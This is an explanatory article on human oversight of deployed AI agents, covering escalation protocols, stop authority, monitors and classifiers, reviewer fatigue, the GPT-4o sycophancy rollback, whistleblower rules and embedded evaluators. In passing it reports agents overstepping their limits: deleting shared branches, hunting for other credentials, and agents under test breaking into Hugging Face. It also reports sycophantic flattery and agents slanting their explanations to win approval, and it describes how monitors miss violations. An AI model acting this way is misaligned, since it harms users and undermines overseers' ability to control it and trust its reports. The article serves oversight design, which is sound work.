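# Human oversight of deployed AI: escalation, objection, incident response and the authority to stop a system

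## What escalation, objection, incident response and a stop each do

Human oversight of deployed AI means that people watch an AI system already in use and intervene when it goes wrong or reaches a decision it should not make alone. They can intervene in four different ways. They can take over a decision that a person or the system passes up to them (escalation), put a disagreement on record (objection), manage a harmful event from the first alarm to the repair (incident response), or halt the system (a stop).

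Laws and company policies tend to group escalation, objection, incident response and stopping a system together. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, places its requirement for a "stop" button inside a general duty of human oversight. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Grouping them together also obscures whether the system keeps running while people decide what to do, which often matters most to those it could harm.

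### The parts of a deployed system

A language model by itself only produces output. If a user asks it to send an email, it produces a request to send one, and nothing is sent until a second program, which has access to the email account, carries out the request. Much of Perez's argument relies on this point. Because the second program is ordinary software, ordinary measures such as revoking a password or closing an account will stop it whatever the model produces. The power to halt the system therefore lies with whoever controls those permissions.

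Engineers call this second program a harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines it as the infrastructure that mediates between a model's output and action outside the model. The paper reserves the term "AI system" for the combined model, harness and application that a user interacts with. An agent is a model joined to a harness that lets it act through tools over many steps.

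Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a user who asks the company's model, Claude, to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the employer's expense software. If the software flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should look up the employer's policy. Anthropic counts four parts of this system as possible points of oversight: the model, which reads the receipts; the harness, which might require the user's confirmation before any claim is submitted; the tools, such as the expense software; and the environment, which is the set of files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Servers underlie all four parts and belong either to the company that runs the model or to a cloud provider.

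The developer is the organisation that trains the model and usually runs it on its own or rented servers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or service, such as a hospital or a bank. In internal deployment, the developer uses a model itself, before or without releasing it to the public, and so is also the deployer. An operator works with the system from day to day. An affected person, such as a patient or a loan applicant, may never use it. Public authorities, meaning regulators and courts, are outside these organisations and can sometimes give orders.

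*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the person who runs a system need not be the person who oversees it. The power to intervene is also divided. According to Perez, an agent's developer, its deployer and the company that runs its infrastructure can each stop only part of the system.

### The four instruments

Escalation means passing a decision or a warning to someone with more authority or knowledge, who must then decide. The agent that pauses over the hotel charge is escalating, and so is a clerk who sends an odd-looking claim to the finance director.

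An objection is a recorded disagreement with a decision. For example, an accountant might write a memo arguing that the agent should not be filing claims at all. Company rules may require someone to answer the memo, but the agent keeps filing claims until someone acts on it.

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, repairing and learning from a harmful or dangerous event. It would begin if the finance department discovered that the agent had been claiming every taxi fare twice. Unlike the other three, it is a programme of work, often by many people, and it uses the others along the way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with systems that slip out of human control, matches containment measures to the severity of the event. The measures it lists for a single organisation include automated kill switches, which are a form of stop, compulsory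 human checkpoints, which are a form of escalation, and limits on the rate of autonomous decisions.

A stop ends or suspends all or part of a system's operation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, concluded that users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, but that few interfaces offered them. One such control would be a partial stop that removes an agent's access to expense software but still lets it read receipts.

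A stop requires both stop capability, the technical means to halt the system at a given point, and stop authority, the recognised power to order or carry out a stop without first getting someone else's consent. Industrial safety law separates stop authority from mere influence. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown (an escalation) and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one (stop authority).

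Each instrument also has a trigger, the evidence or event that permits or requires its use. Perez asks four questions about a stop: what can be halted, who may halt it, what evidence justifies the halt, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, where anyone who sees a trapped rider may press the button, but nearly every answer is disputed for AI agents.

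| Instrument | Who can start it | What evidence it needs | What the system does meanwhile | How fast it acts | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The agent, its operator, or an automatic rule | A case beyond someone's authority or competence; doubt can be enough | Keeps running, unless a rule holds the disputed action | As fast as the person at the other end answers | Everything, if nobody answers; also any step the system took before asking |
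| Objection | Anyone with a channel for it, including staff and affected people | A reason for disagreeing, often without proof of harm | Keeps running, unless a rule suspends the decision | Usually slowly, at the pace of a review | The decision stands until someone with authority changes it |
| Incident response | Those responsible for the system, after an alarm or a report | Signs of harm or of serious danger | Depends on the containment that the responders choose | Containment can be quick; repair and learning take much longer | Harm that nobody can reverse |
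| Stop | A person with both authority and access, or an automatic control | A threshold fixed in advance, or a judgment on the spot | Halts, wholly or in part | Often at once where it takes hold, though deciding on it may take far longer | The cause, the effects already produced, and activity that continues elsewhere |

### Suspensive effect

Only a stop by itself changes whether the system, or some part of it, is running. The system keeps running while an escalation waits for an answer, and it keeps running after someone files an objection. Incident response may eventually produce a repaired version, but the faulty one stays in use until somebody halts or replaces it. Escalation, objection and incident response affect the running system only if they end in a stop or if a rule gives them suspensive effect, which means the disputed action is paused until someone has answered.

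*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a short rule of this kind as a protocol for agents. When a trigger fires, a control component outside the agent puts the session into a pending state and sends a request to a named person. While the session is pending, the agent may not change whatever it is working on. The pending state lasts until a valid decision arrives, which can be to terminate, or until the time allowed runs out. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body that hosts it. It does show that a program outside the agent has to enforce the pause, so that it holds whether or not the model cooperates.

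If an agent escalates a decision without pausing for an answer, the human may have no control over the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible action has been taken as "notification rather than control".

Pausing everything also tempts an organisation to ask for human decisions less often, because its agents stand idle while they wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests having the control software trace which of the agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting a decision, suspend only those, and check them against current conditions before letting them proceed. For example, the hotel claim waits while the agent submits the taxi receipts. A hold like this is a small stop that a rule starts automatically, which is why escalation with suspensive effect is so much stronger than escalation without it.

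Objections seldom have any such effect. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic objected to a stop order from the US Commerce Department, which required it to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the safeguard bypass behind the order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. According to Perez, the objection went on record and the models stayed off. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the bypass.

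The classifier served as a restart condition. A restart condition sets out what someone must show, and to whom, before a stopped system may run again. Perez finds that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect these conditions.

Stopping a system can itself cause damage. A chemical plant keeps heat and pressure under control while it runs, and an abrupt halt can release them, so operators shut it down in a fixed order to reach a safe state. An AI system is in a safe state when it has halted and causes no further harm, including through unfinished work. An agent stopped mid-task may leave behind scheduled jobs and instructions already sent to other systems, and a safe stop has to deal with each of them.

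### Oversight, control and monitoring

The distinction between instruments that act and instruments that only prompt others to act resembles an older one between control and oversight. Management scholars have described control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, adapt these concepts to AI. In their account, control is operational, takes place before or while the system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either part of governance and policy or happens after the fact, and it mostly detects failures, remedies them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones.

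Manheim and Homewood's most useful claim is that oversight cannot prevent harm without control. An anomaly detector that alerts an engineer is preventive oversight, but the alert averts harm only if the engineer has some means of intervening in time, which *Secure human oversight of AI* calls causal power. Manheim and Homewood also describe the opposite failure, in which people whose whole job is to approve a decision that a computer has already determined make an automated process look as if it involves human judgment.

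In this scheme, shutdown procedures count as control, while tiered escalation, appeals to a human reviewer and reviews after an accident count as oversight. The four instruments fit this division well but not perfectly. Escalation involves some control when it pauses the disputed action, and so does incident response when it has to contain harm. The classification also partly depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. A manager could describe it as an automated process under oversight or as one larger system that includes the inspector.

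Other bodies define "oversight" more broadly, such as the EU's data protection supervisor, which includes the ability to intervene (EDPS, 2025). A policy that promises human oversight may therefore mean that a person can halt the system, or only that someone reads the logs. Perez notes that a stop need not involve a human, since some machines halt themselves and summon a person afterwards.

Monitoring is easy to take for a fifth instrument. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, define it as any type of measurement, which covers tracking, evaluation and the gathering of information. They sort it into six categories by what it checks:

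- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its service is consistent
- how it serves the people who use it
- its security
- its compliance with rules
- its large-scale effects on people

Measurement can trigger a response, but it does not itself change the system. A drop in accuracy may lead an operator to escalate, a log may give a rejected applicant grounds to object, and a security alert may lead staff to open an incident. Even in a chemical plant with automatic shutdown, the sensor only measures the pressure, while separate logic and valves shut the plant down. Anyone who counts a dashboard as a safeguard still has to specify who or what will act on the information it displays.

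### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight differently, by who is watching and over what span of time. It proposes at least three layers and illustrates them with a hospital that uses AI to read medical scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a system designer watches many cases for drift, a gradual change in how well the model works, and eventually retrains the model. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. The layers are roles, so the same radiologist can work with the tool, oversee it and report a pattern of errors to the designers.

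Each of the four instruments can involve more than one of these layers. Escalation is the main link between layers, since an overseer who finds a risk too big to handle alone reports it to another layer. A stop can also come from more than one level. An overseer in the real-time layer can halt a single output. In another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor. The suspension is a partial stop, and the two notifications are the start of incident response.

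Gaube and colleagues write that an intervention can correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, or retrain or redesign the system. Their list only partly matches the four mechanisms in this section. A radiologist who rewrites a report corrects one output while the system keeps running. That override is on their list, but it is not a stop, and it is an escalation only if someone passed the case up. Objection is missing from their list, and every intervention they do include belongs to a person with an assigned oversight role. A patient who disputes a diagnosis has no such role, and appears in their scheme only as a source of reports for the compliance officer.

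## Escalation: how a decision passes from a system to a person

An escalation has a trigger, a message, a recipient and an answer, and it can fail at any of them. Sato's draft Human Escalation Mechanism is a useful specification because it sets out what should happen at each step, including when no answer comes. The draft has no formal standing, however, and expires in March 2027 unless Sato updates it.

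### What sets off an escalation

The simplest trigger is a list of actions the agent may not take alone, such as deleting records or paying out money. The deployer writes the list, and the control software holds any request for an action on it. Under Sato's draft, deployers can require confirmation before irreversible actions, and human review is compulsory in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations. In one of the draft's examples, an agent has permission to move a patient on to the next cycle of chemotherapy, but the software pauses it before it acts and sends the case to the patient's oncologist, who approves the step within a set time window.

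Rules cover only the actions somebody thought to list. For other actions, the agent's own doubt can trigger escalation. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent consult four layers of rules before any consequential action: those of the whole organisation, the workflow, the particular agent and the situation. The agent then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates. They concede that a language model can reach different verdicts on the same question in different runs, and that hostile text in its input can lead it to break a rule.

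Agents stop to ask questions fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to request approval before an action. The largest group, 35%, offered the user a choice between approaches. Most of these questions were about how to do the job, so they are weak evidence of whether the agent would notice a dangerous step.

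Escalation that depends on the agent's doubt also fails when the agent is confident and wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from an internal log of such incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a codebase), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. Another agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials when it should have asked.

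A monitor outside the agent can raise an alarm in cases like these. Sato's draft requires the control software to act on what it can observe for the most serious triggers, such as evidence of severe harm or a breach of the law, without waiting for the agent to declare uncertainty. If the software escalates when the agent has signalled no doubt, the log records the mismatch. A deployer who reads those entries over several months would learn how far to trust the agent's requests for help.

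### The message and the person who receives it

Sato's message gives the reviewer the reason for the escalation, the agent's goal, its confidence and the action it proposes. It also lists the people to contact, in order, and how long each has. If the message offers a choice, it must give two to five options and state plainly what each would do and whether it can be reversed. The wording must not push the reviewer. "This action will delete the booking record" is acceptable, but adding "unfortunately" to it is not.

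These restrictions exist because the agent writes some of the text and could slant it towards approval. Anthropic met the same problem when it built an automated reviewer for Claude Code. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A human reviewer who reads the agent's case for an action is presumably open to the same influence.

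The message then goes to a named person, because each reader of a shared inbox can assume that someone else will deal with it. In Sato's design, if a message can't be delivered to one person on a list, the software immediately tries the next. It accepts a decision only with a valid digital signature from someone on the list, and the agent cannot see who those people are.

The recipient can approve the action, approve it with conditions, substitute a different action, end the session, ask for more time, or authorise more computing budget if the agent has run short. After an approval, the software checks the action against the organisation's rules again and blocks it if they forbid it, so a careless or persuaded reviewer cannot override those rules.

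The draft requires reviewers to give a written reason for ending a session, but usually not for approving, except in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations. Auditors will want to know why someone ended a session, but the rule discourages caution because approving is less work for a busy reviewer.

### If nobody answers

Sato gives each person at least 60 seconds. The software sends reminders, by default after five minutes of silence, and after three unanswered reminders it treats the person as absent. The next person must receive the request within 30 seconds after the previous person's time runs out. The deployer must choose in advance what happens if nobody on the list answers: either the work stays suspended until someone restores it by hand, or the session ends.

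What the agent does while it waits for a person's decision is a separate choice. The three common defaults are to block the action, let it continue, or switch to a safe alternative after a time limit.

Sato's draft blocks the agent from acting while it waits for a person's decision, though the agent may still read and plan. Blocking is the natural default for a payment or a deletion. However, it leaves agents idle and creates a new weakness, since anyone who can trigger escalations can stop the work. The draft therefore limits how often a single agent session may trigger them.

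Letting an action continue makes sense when someone can undo it later. Most agent actions may be reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, were irreversible. At that rate, a deployer whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would have to block 80. However, the estimate relies on Claude's judgment of individual calls, and a series of reversible steps can lead to an irreversible one. Sato allows automatic approval after a timeout for some minor actions but prohibits it for high-value ones.

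When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job instead of waiting for the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user, or ends the run if the agent is unattended. A mistaken block therefore causes little delay, and the software never treats silence as consent. The limits matter because an agent that can keep trying may eventually find a harmful action that the classifier lets through.

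### When an escalation is worth its cost

All of these defaults trade possible harm against delay, and a simple rule expresses the trade. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *R* the cost of a review and *D* the cost of the delay. The agent should escalate when

*p* × *L* > *R* + *D*

Suppose the expense agent from the previous section is about to submit a $2,000 hotel claim. The claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the company could not recover the money, so the expected loss is $20. If asking an accountant costs $5 ($3 for three minutes of their time and $2 for the delay), the agent should ask. For a $200 taxi claim with the same chance of error, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should go ahead.

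Values for *p* and *L* are hard to find. A monitor can estimate the probability of an error, but someone has to decide how bad the error would be. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) separate these tasks by having software calculate the probability of a safety violation and letting the deployer choose the probability at which the software intervenes. They think this threshold should be lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. The rule can also mislead when the costs fall on different people. A bank pays for its own reviews, but the applicant bears much of the loss from a wrongly refused loan, so a bank that counts only its own losses will escalate too rarely.

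Reviewing time also limits how many cases can be escalated. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes. If the agents escalate 2% of their actions, people have to review 200 cases, which takes 10 hours. At 10%, there are 1,000 cases, which take 50 hours, more than six people can do in an eight-hour day. An organisation with only 10 hours of reviewing time a day would then have to rank the cases that pass the test by expected loss and review the top 200.

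False alarms alone can use up the time people have for review. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took inside the company. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%. If a person spent three minutes on each mistaken block, review would take about 42 hours with the filter alone and about two hours with both stages. However, adding the second check also raised the share of overreaching actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases.

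### How people handle approval requests

The rule also assumes that a reviewer will catch the error, and the evidence for this is weak. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command that might change something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger questions, although they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

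An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only six that testers had refused.

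Testers also showed approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with many similar requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than a developer at work because they were using a test environment, not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product. But data from real use showed a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because people may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems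 that customers depend on) themselves.

Many users turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

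Anthropic concludes from this that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its data support it for software, where people can test the agent's work and usually undo it. The argument is much weaker for a bank transfer, because a person can interrupt the agent only after it has begun to act.

### Automation bias

Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the reason is probably automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Some testers may also have just wanted to finish a paid task.

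The problem is older than AI agents. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies offer false reassurance as a result, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to escape responsibility for the harm. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green attributes some of these failures to overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads.

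Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process.

Sato tries to detect inattention as it happens. The control software scores each reviewer's readiness from 0 to 1. Answer speed counts for 25% of the score. The variety of the decisions, the share that come with written reasons and the length of the session count for 20% each, and signs of emotional strain for 15%. Someone who has approved ten requests in a row in under three seconds each, and has given no reasons where the draft recommends them, scores at most 0.35, even early in a session and with no signs of strain. That is below the threshold of 0.40, so the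 software blocks further approvals from that person for half an hour.

The score measures how a reviewer behaves, and a slow reviewer can still be wrong. An attacker could also exploit the enforced break by flooding a reviewer with trivial requests, so that the reviewer is on a break when an important one arrives. Sato therefore requires a second person on the list. If a single agent session produced more than 40% of the requests behind the low score, Sato also requires an alert instead of the break.

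Anthropic hands most approvals to the classifier. This spares people the routine requests, but no person sees most actions before they happen, and the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

A deployer could produce the evidence that Green asks for by repeating Anthropic's experiment on its own reviewers. It would slip in a few harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many the reviewers refuse. The result gives a better version of the escalation rule. If *q* is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, a review is worth its cost only when

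*q* × *p* × *L* > *R* + *D*

For the $2,000 hotel claim, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of errors would prevent an expected loss of $2.72 at a cost of $5. But inattentive reviewers don't always justify letting the agent act alone. If the possible loss is large and *q* is small, the deployer should find a better check or forbid the action.

### Gradual drift

Even an attentive reviewer who sees each request separately may find nothing to object to. Suppose an agent reads customer feedback, saves a summary and emails it to the team. Every step is normal, but the email may contain customers' personal details. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this pattern safety drift, and built a monitor that estimates where a sequence of actions is heading.

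The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It uses these to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent reaches "violated" if it has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then counted how often agents moved from one level to another in 285 recorded runs. At each step, an agent at the mild level stayed there 74% of the time, rose to elevated 13% of the time and went straight to violated 13% of the time. An agent at the elevated level moved to violated 7% of the time. An agent at the mild level therefore has about a 24% chance of committing a violation within two steps (0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07). The same method gives the chance over any number of steps, and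 is called an absorbing Markov chain because one state has no exit. The monitor intervenes when the chance of a violation passes a threshold.

The chance of a violation depended heavily on the type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. The monitor therefore uses separate figures for each type of task.

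In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. It also wrongly flagged four of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the harmless runs.

However, flagging every communication and data-handling task at the outset, without watching the agent, would have done about as well. These tasks accounted for 180 of the 186 violations across the study's 357 runs, so this method would have caught 97% of violations while wrongly flagging 20 of the 171 harmless runs, or 12%. The study is good evidence that the type of task predicts violations, but weak evidence that tracking the agent's steps improves the prediction much.

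The monitor also cannot inspect the content of what the agent sends, so it counts an email as a violation even if the agent first removed all the personal details. This may be why all 100 communication runs ended in a violation. All the tasks were simulations, nearly all the runs used a single model, and the monitor needs to be given the type of task in advance.

A warning of 3.7 steps may also last only a few seconds, since the median turn in Claude Code takes about 45 seconds and can contain several steps. A person could hardly read the alarm in that time, let alone judge it, so the warning helps a human reviewer only if the software pauses the agent when it raises the alarm.

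### Escalation between staff

A reviewer who can't settle a case has to pass it to someone else. Organisations that run software already have a routine for this, built on severity levels, on-call duty and deadlines.

A severity level fixes in advance how urgent a type of problem is, so that whoever notices it at night doesn't have to argue about its urgency. For research, Anthropic graded the flagged Claude Code sessions on a severity scale. A reversible change to the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10. A deployer could assign people and deadlines to the levels of such a scale. A level 2 problem might wait until the next working day, a level 7 problem might require paging an engineer, and a level 10 problem might require paging an engineer and a senior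 manager at the same time.

Nobody knows the true severity at first, so the level should reflect both how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is. A one-in-ten chance that an agent is leaking the company's source code deserves a faster response than the certain loss of a scratch file. In Sato's draft, when an agent comes across a possible breach of the law, the message to staff also grades the evidence as suspicious, probable or evident and includes any deadline for reporting the matter to the authorities.

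On-call duty means one named person is reachable at any hour, with a second person as backup. The person on call needs one deadline for acknowledging the message and another for deciding what to do. The acknowledgement deadline can be short because it only serves to establish whether the backup has to take over. The decision deadline depends on how fast the harm could grow. Sato lets each person postpone a decision once, by no more than the time originally allowed. If the on-call engineer has no power to pause the agent and must refer the case to a manager, the time for a decision should run from the original alarm. Otherwise each handover restarts the time limit while the agent keeps working.

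## Objection: how staff, outside evaluators, affected people and models register disagreement

An escalation is a request for a decision, whereas an objection usually comes from a person who thinks someone else has made the wrong decision, or is about to, and who has no power to change it. An objection's value depends on whether anyone has to answer it, how soon, whether the disputed action is paused in the meantime, and what protects the objector. These conditions differ greatly for employees, outside evaluators, people subject to AI decisions and the models themselves.

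### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, although some of its own testers had concerns. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers the decision to launch and what followed.

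The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal (a score that steers a model's training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experts also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests in the launch process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh the experts' vague unease against good results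 from the tests and the user trial, and it decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

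OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, and the company committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence even when user tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned trials with volunteers before some launches.

Under the old process, no one had to answer the testers' doubts, and a launch could go ahead without an answer. The new rules give those doubts more weight, but a doubt doesn't automatically pause a launch, because the company still decides whether it is a reason to block. When OpenAI announced the rules, it didn't say who must reply to testers or set a deadline for replies.

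### Staff channels and whistleblower law

A formal reporting channel would probably not have helped the testers, because such channels deal mainly with broken rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes one in detail. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously or by name, and can choose between at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member.

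Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, recording its findings and protecting the reporter from retaliation. It updates the board on reports every quarter, and promptly if it substantiates one involving a material safety risk. The policy sets no deadline for the investigation, and nothing pauses while it runs. In March, Anthropic (2026) also published an update that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI, which analyses whistleblowing policies at AI companies, noted that an earlier version of these reporting rules was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handled violations of law and other misconduct under separate, unpublished policies.

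An employee who disagrees with a decision that breaks no rule has a weaker way to object. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff can comment on the draft, and their comments go with it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, also receive the comments, but normally after the decision. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

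Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can complain if the public version leaves out something important. This check is useful because objectors need the same information the company has.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, directs staff who suspect a breach to the company's general procedure for raising concerns. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, names the internal councils that approve safety plans but sets out no channel for staff who disagree with them.

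California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal protection for employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a tester who thought a chatbot's personality was slightly off would have had difficulty qualifying for protection. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month and inform their directors every quarter.

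The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. The organisation that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the reporter is later treated badly at work, the employer has to prove that this was not retaliation. The AI Act applies these rules to reports of breaches of the act itself. Neither law suspends the AI system while a report is being handled.

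Staff can also object together and in public. Perez describes a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. Signing was probably less risky than most dissent, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal the same day.

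### Outside evaluators

Evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An evaluator who works inside the company can object earlier and with better evidence.

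Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

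Outside evaluators' right to publish is less useful if the evidence has to stay secret. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company removed nothing. A few weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluators saw far more internal data. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the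 first review used only the internal Risk Report and so contained less that Anthropic might want to hide.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why outsiders need to see the evidence behind a verdict about risk as well as the verdict. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders can't develop safety standards without seeing what the judgments are based on.

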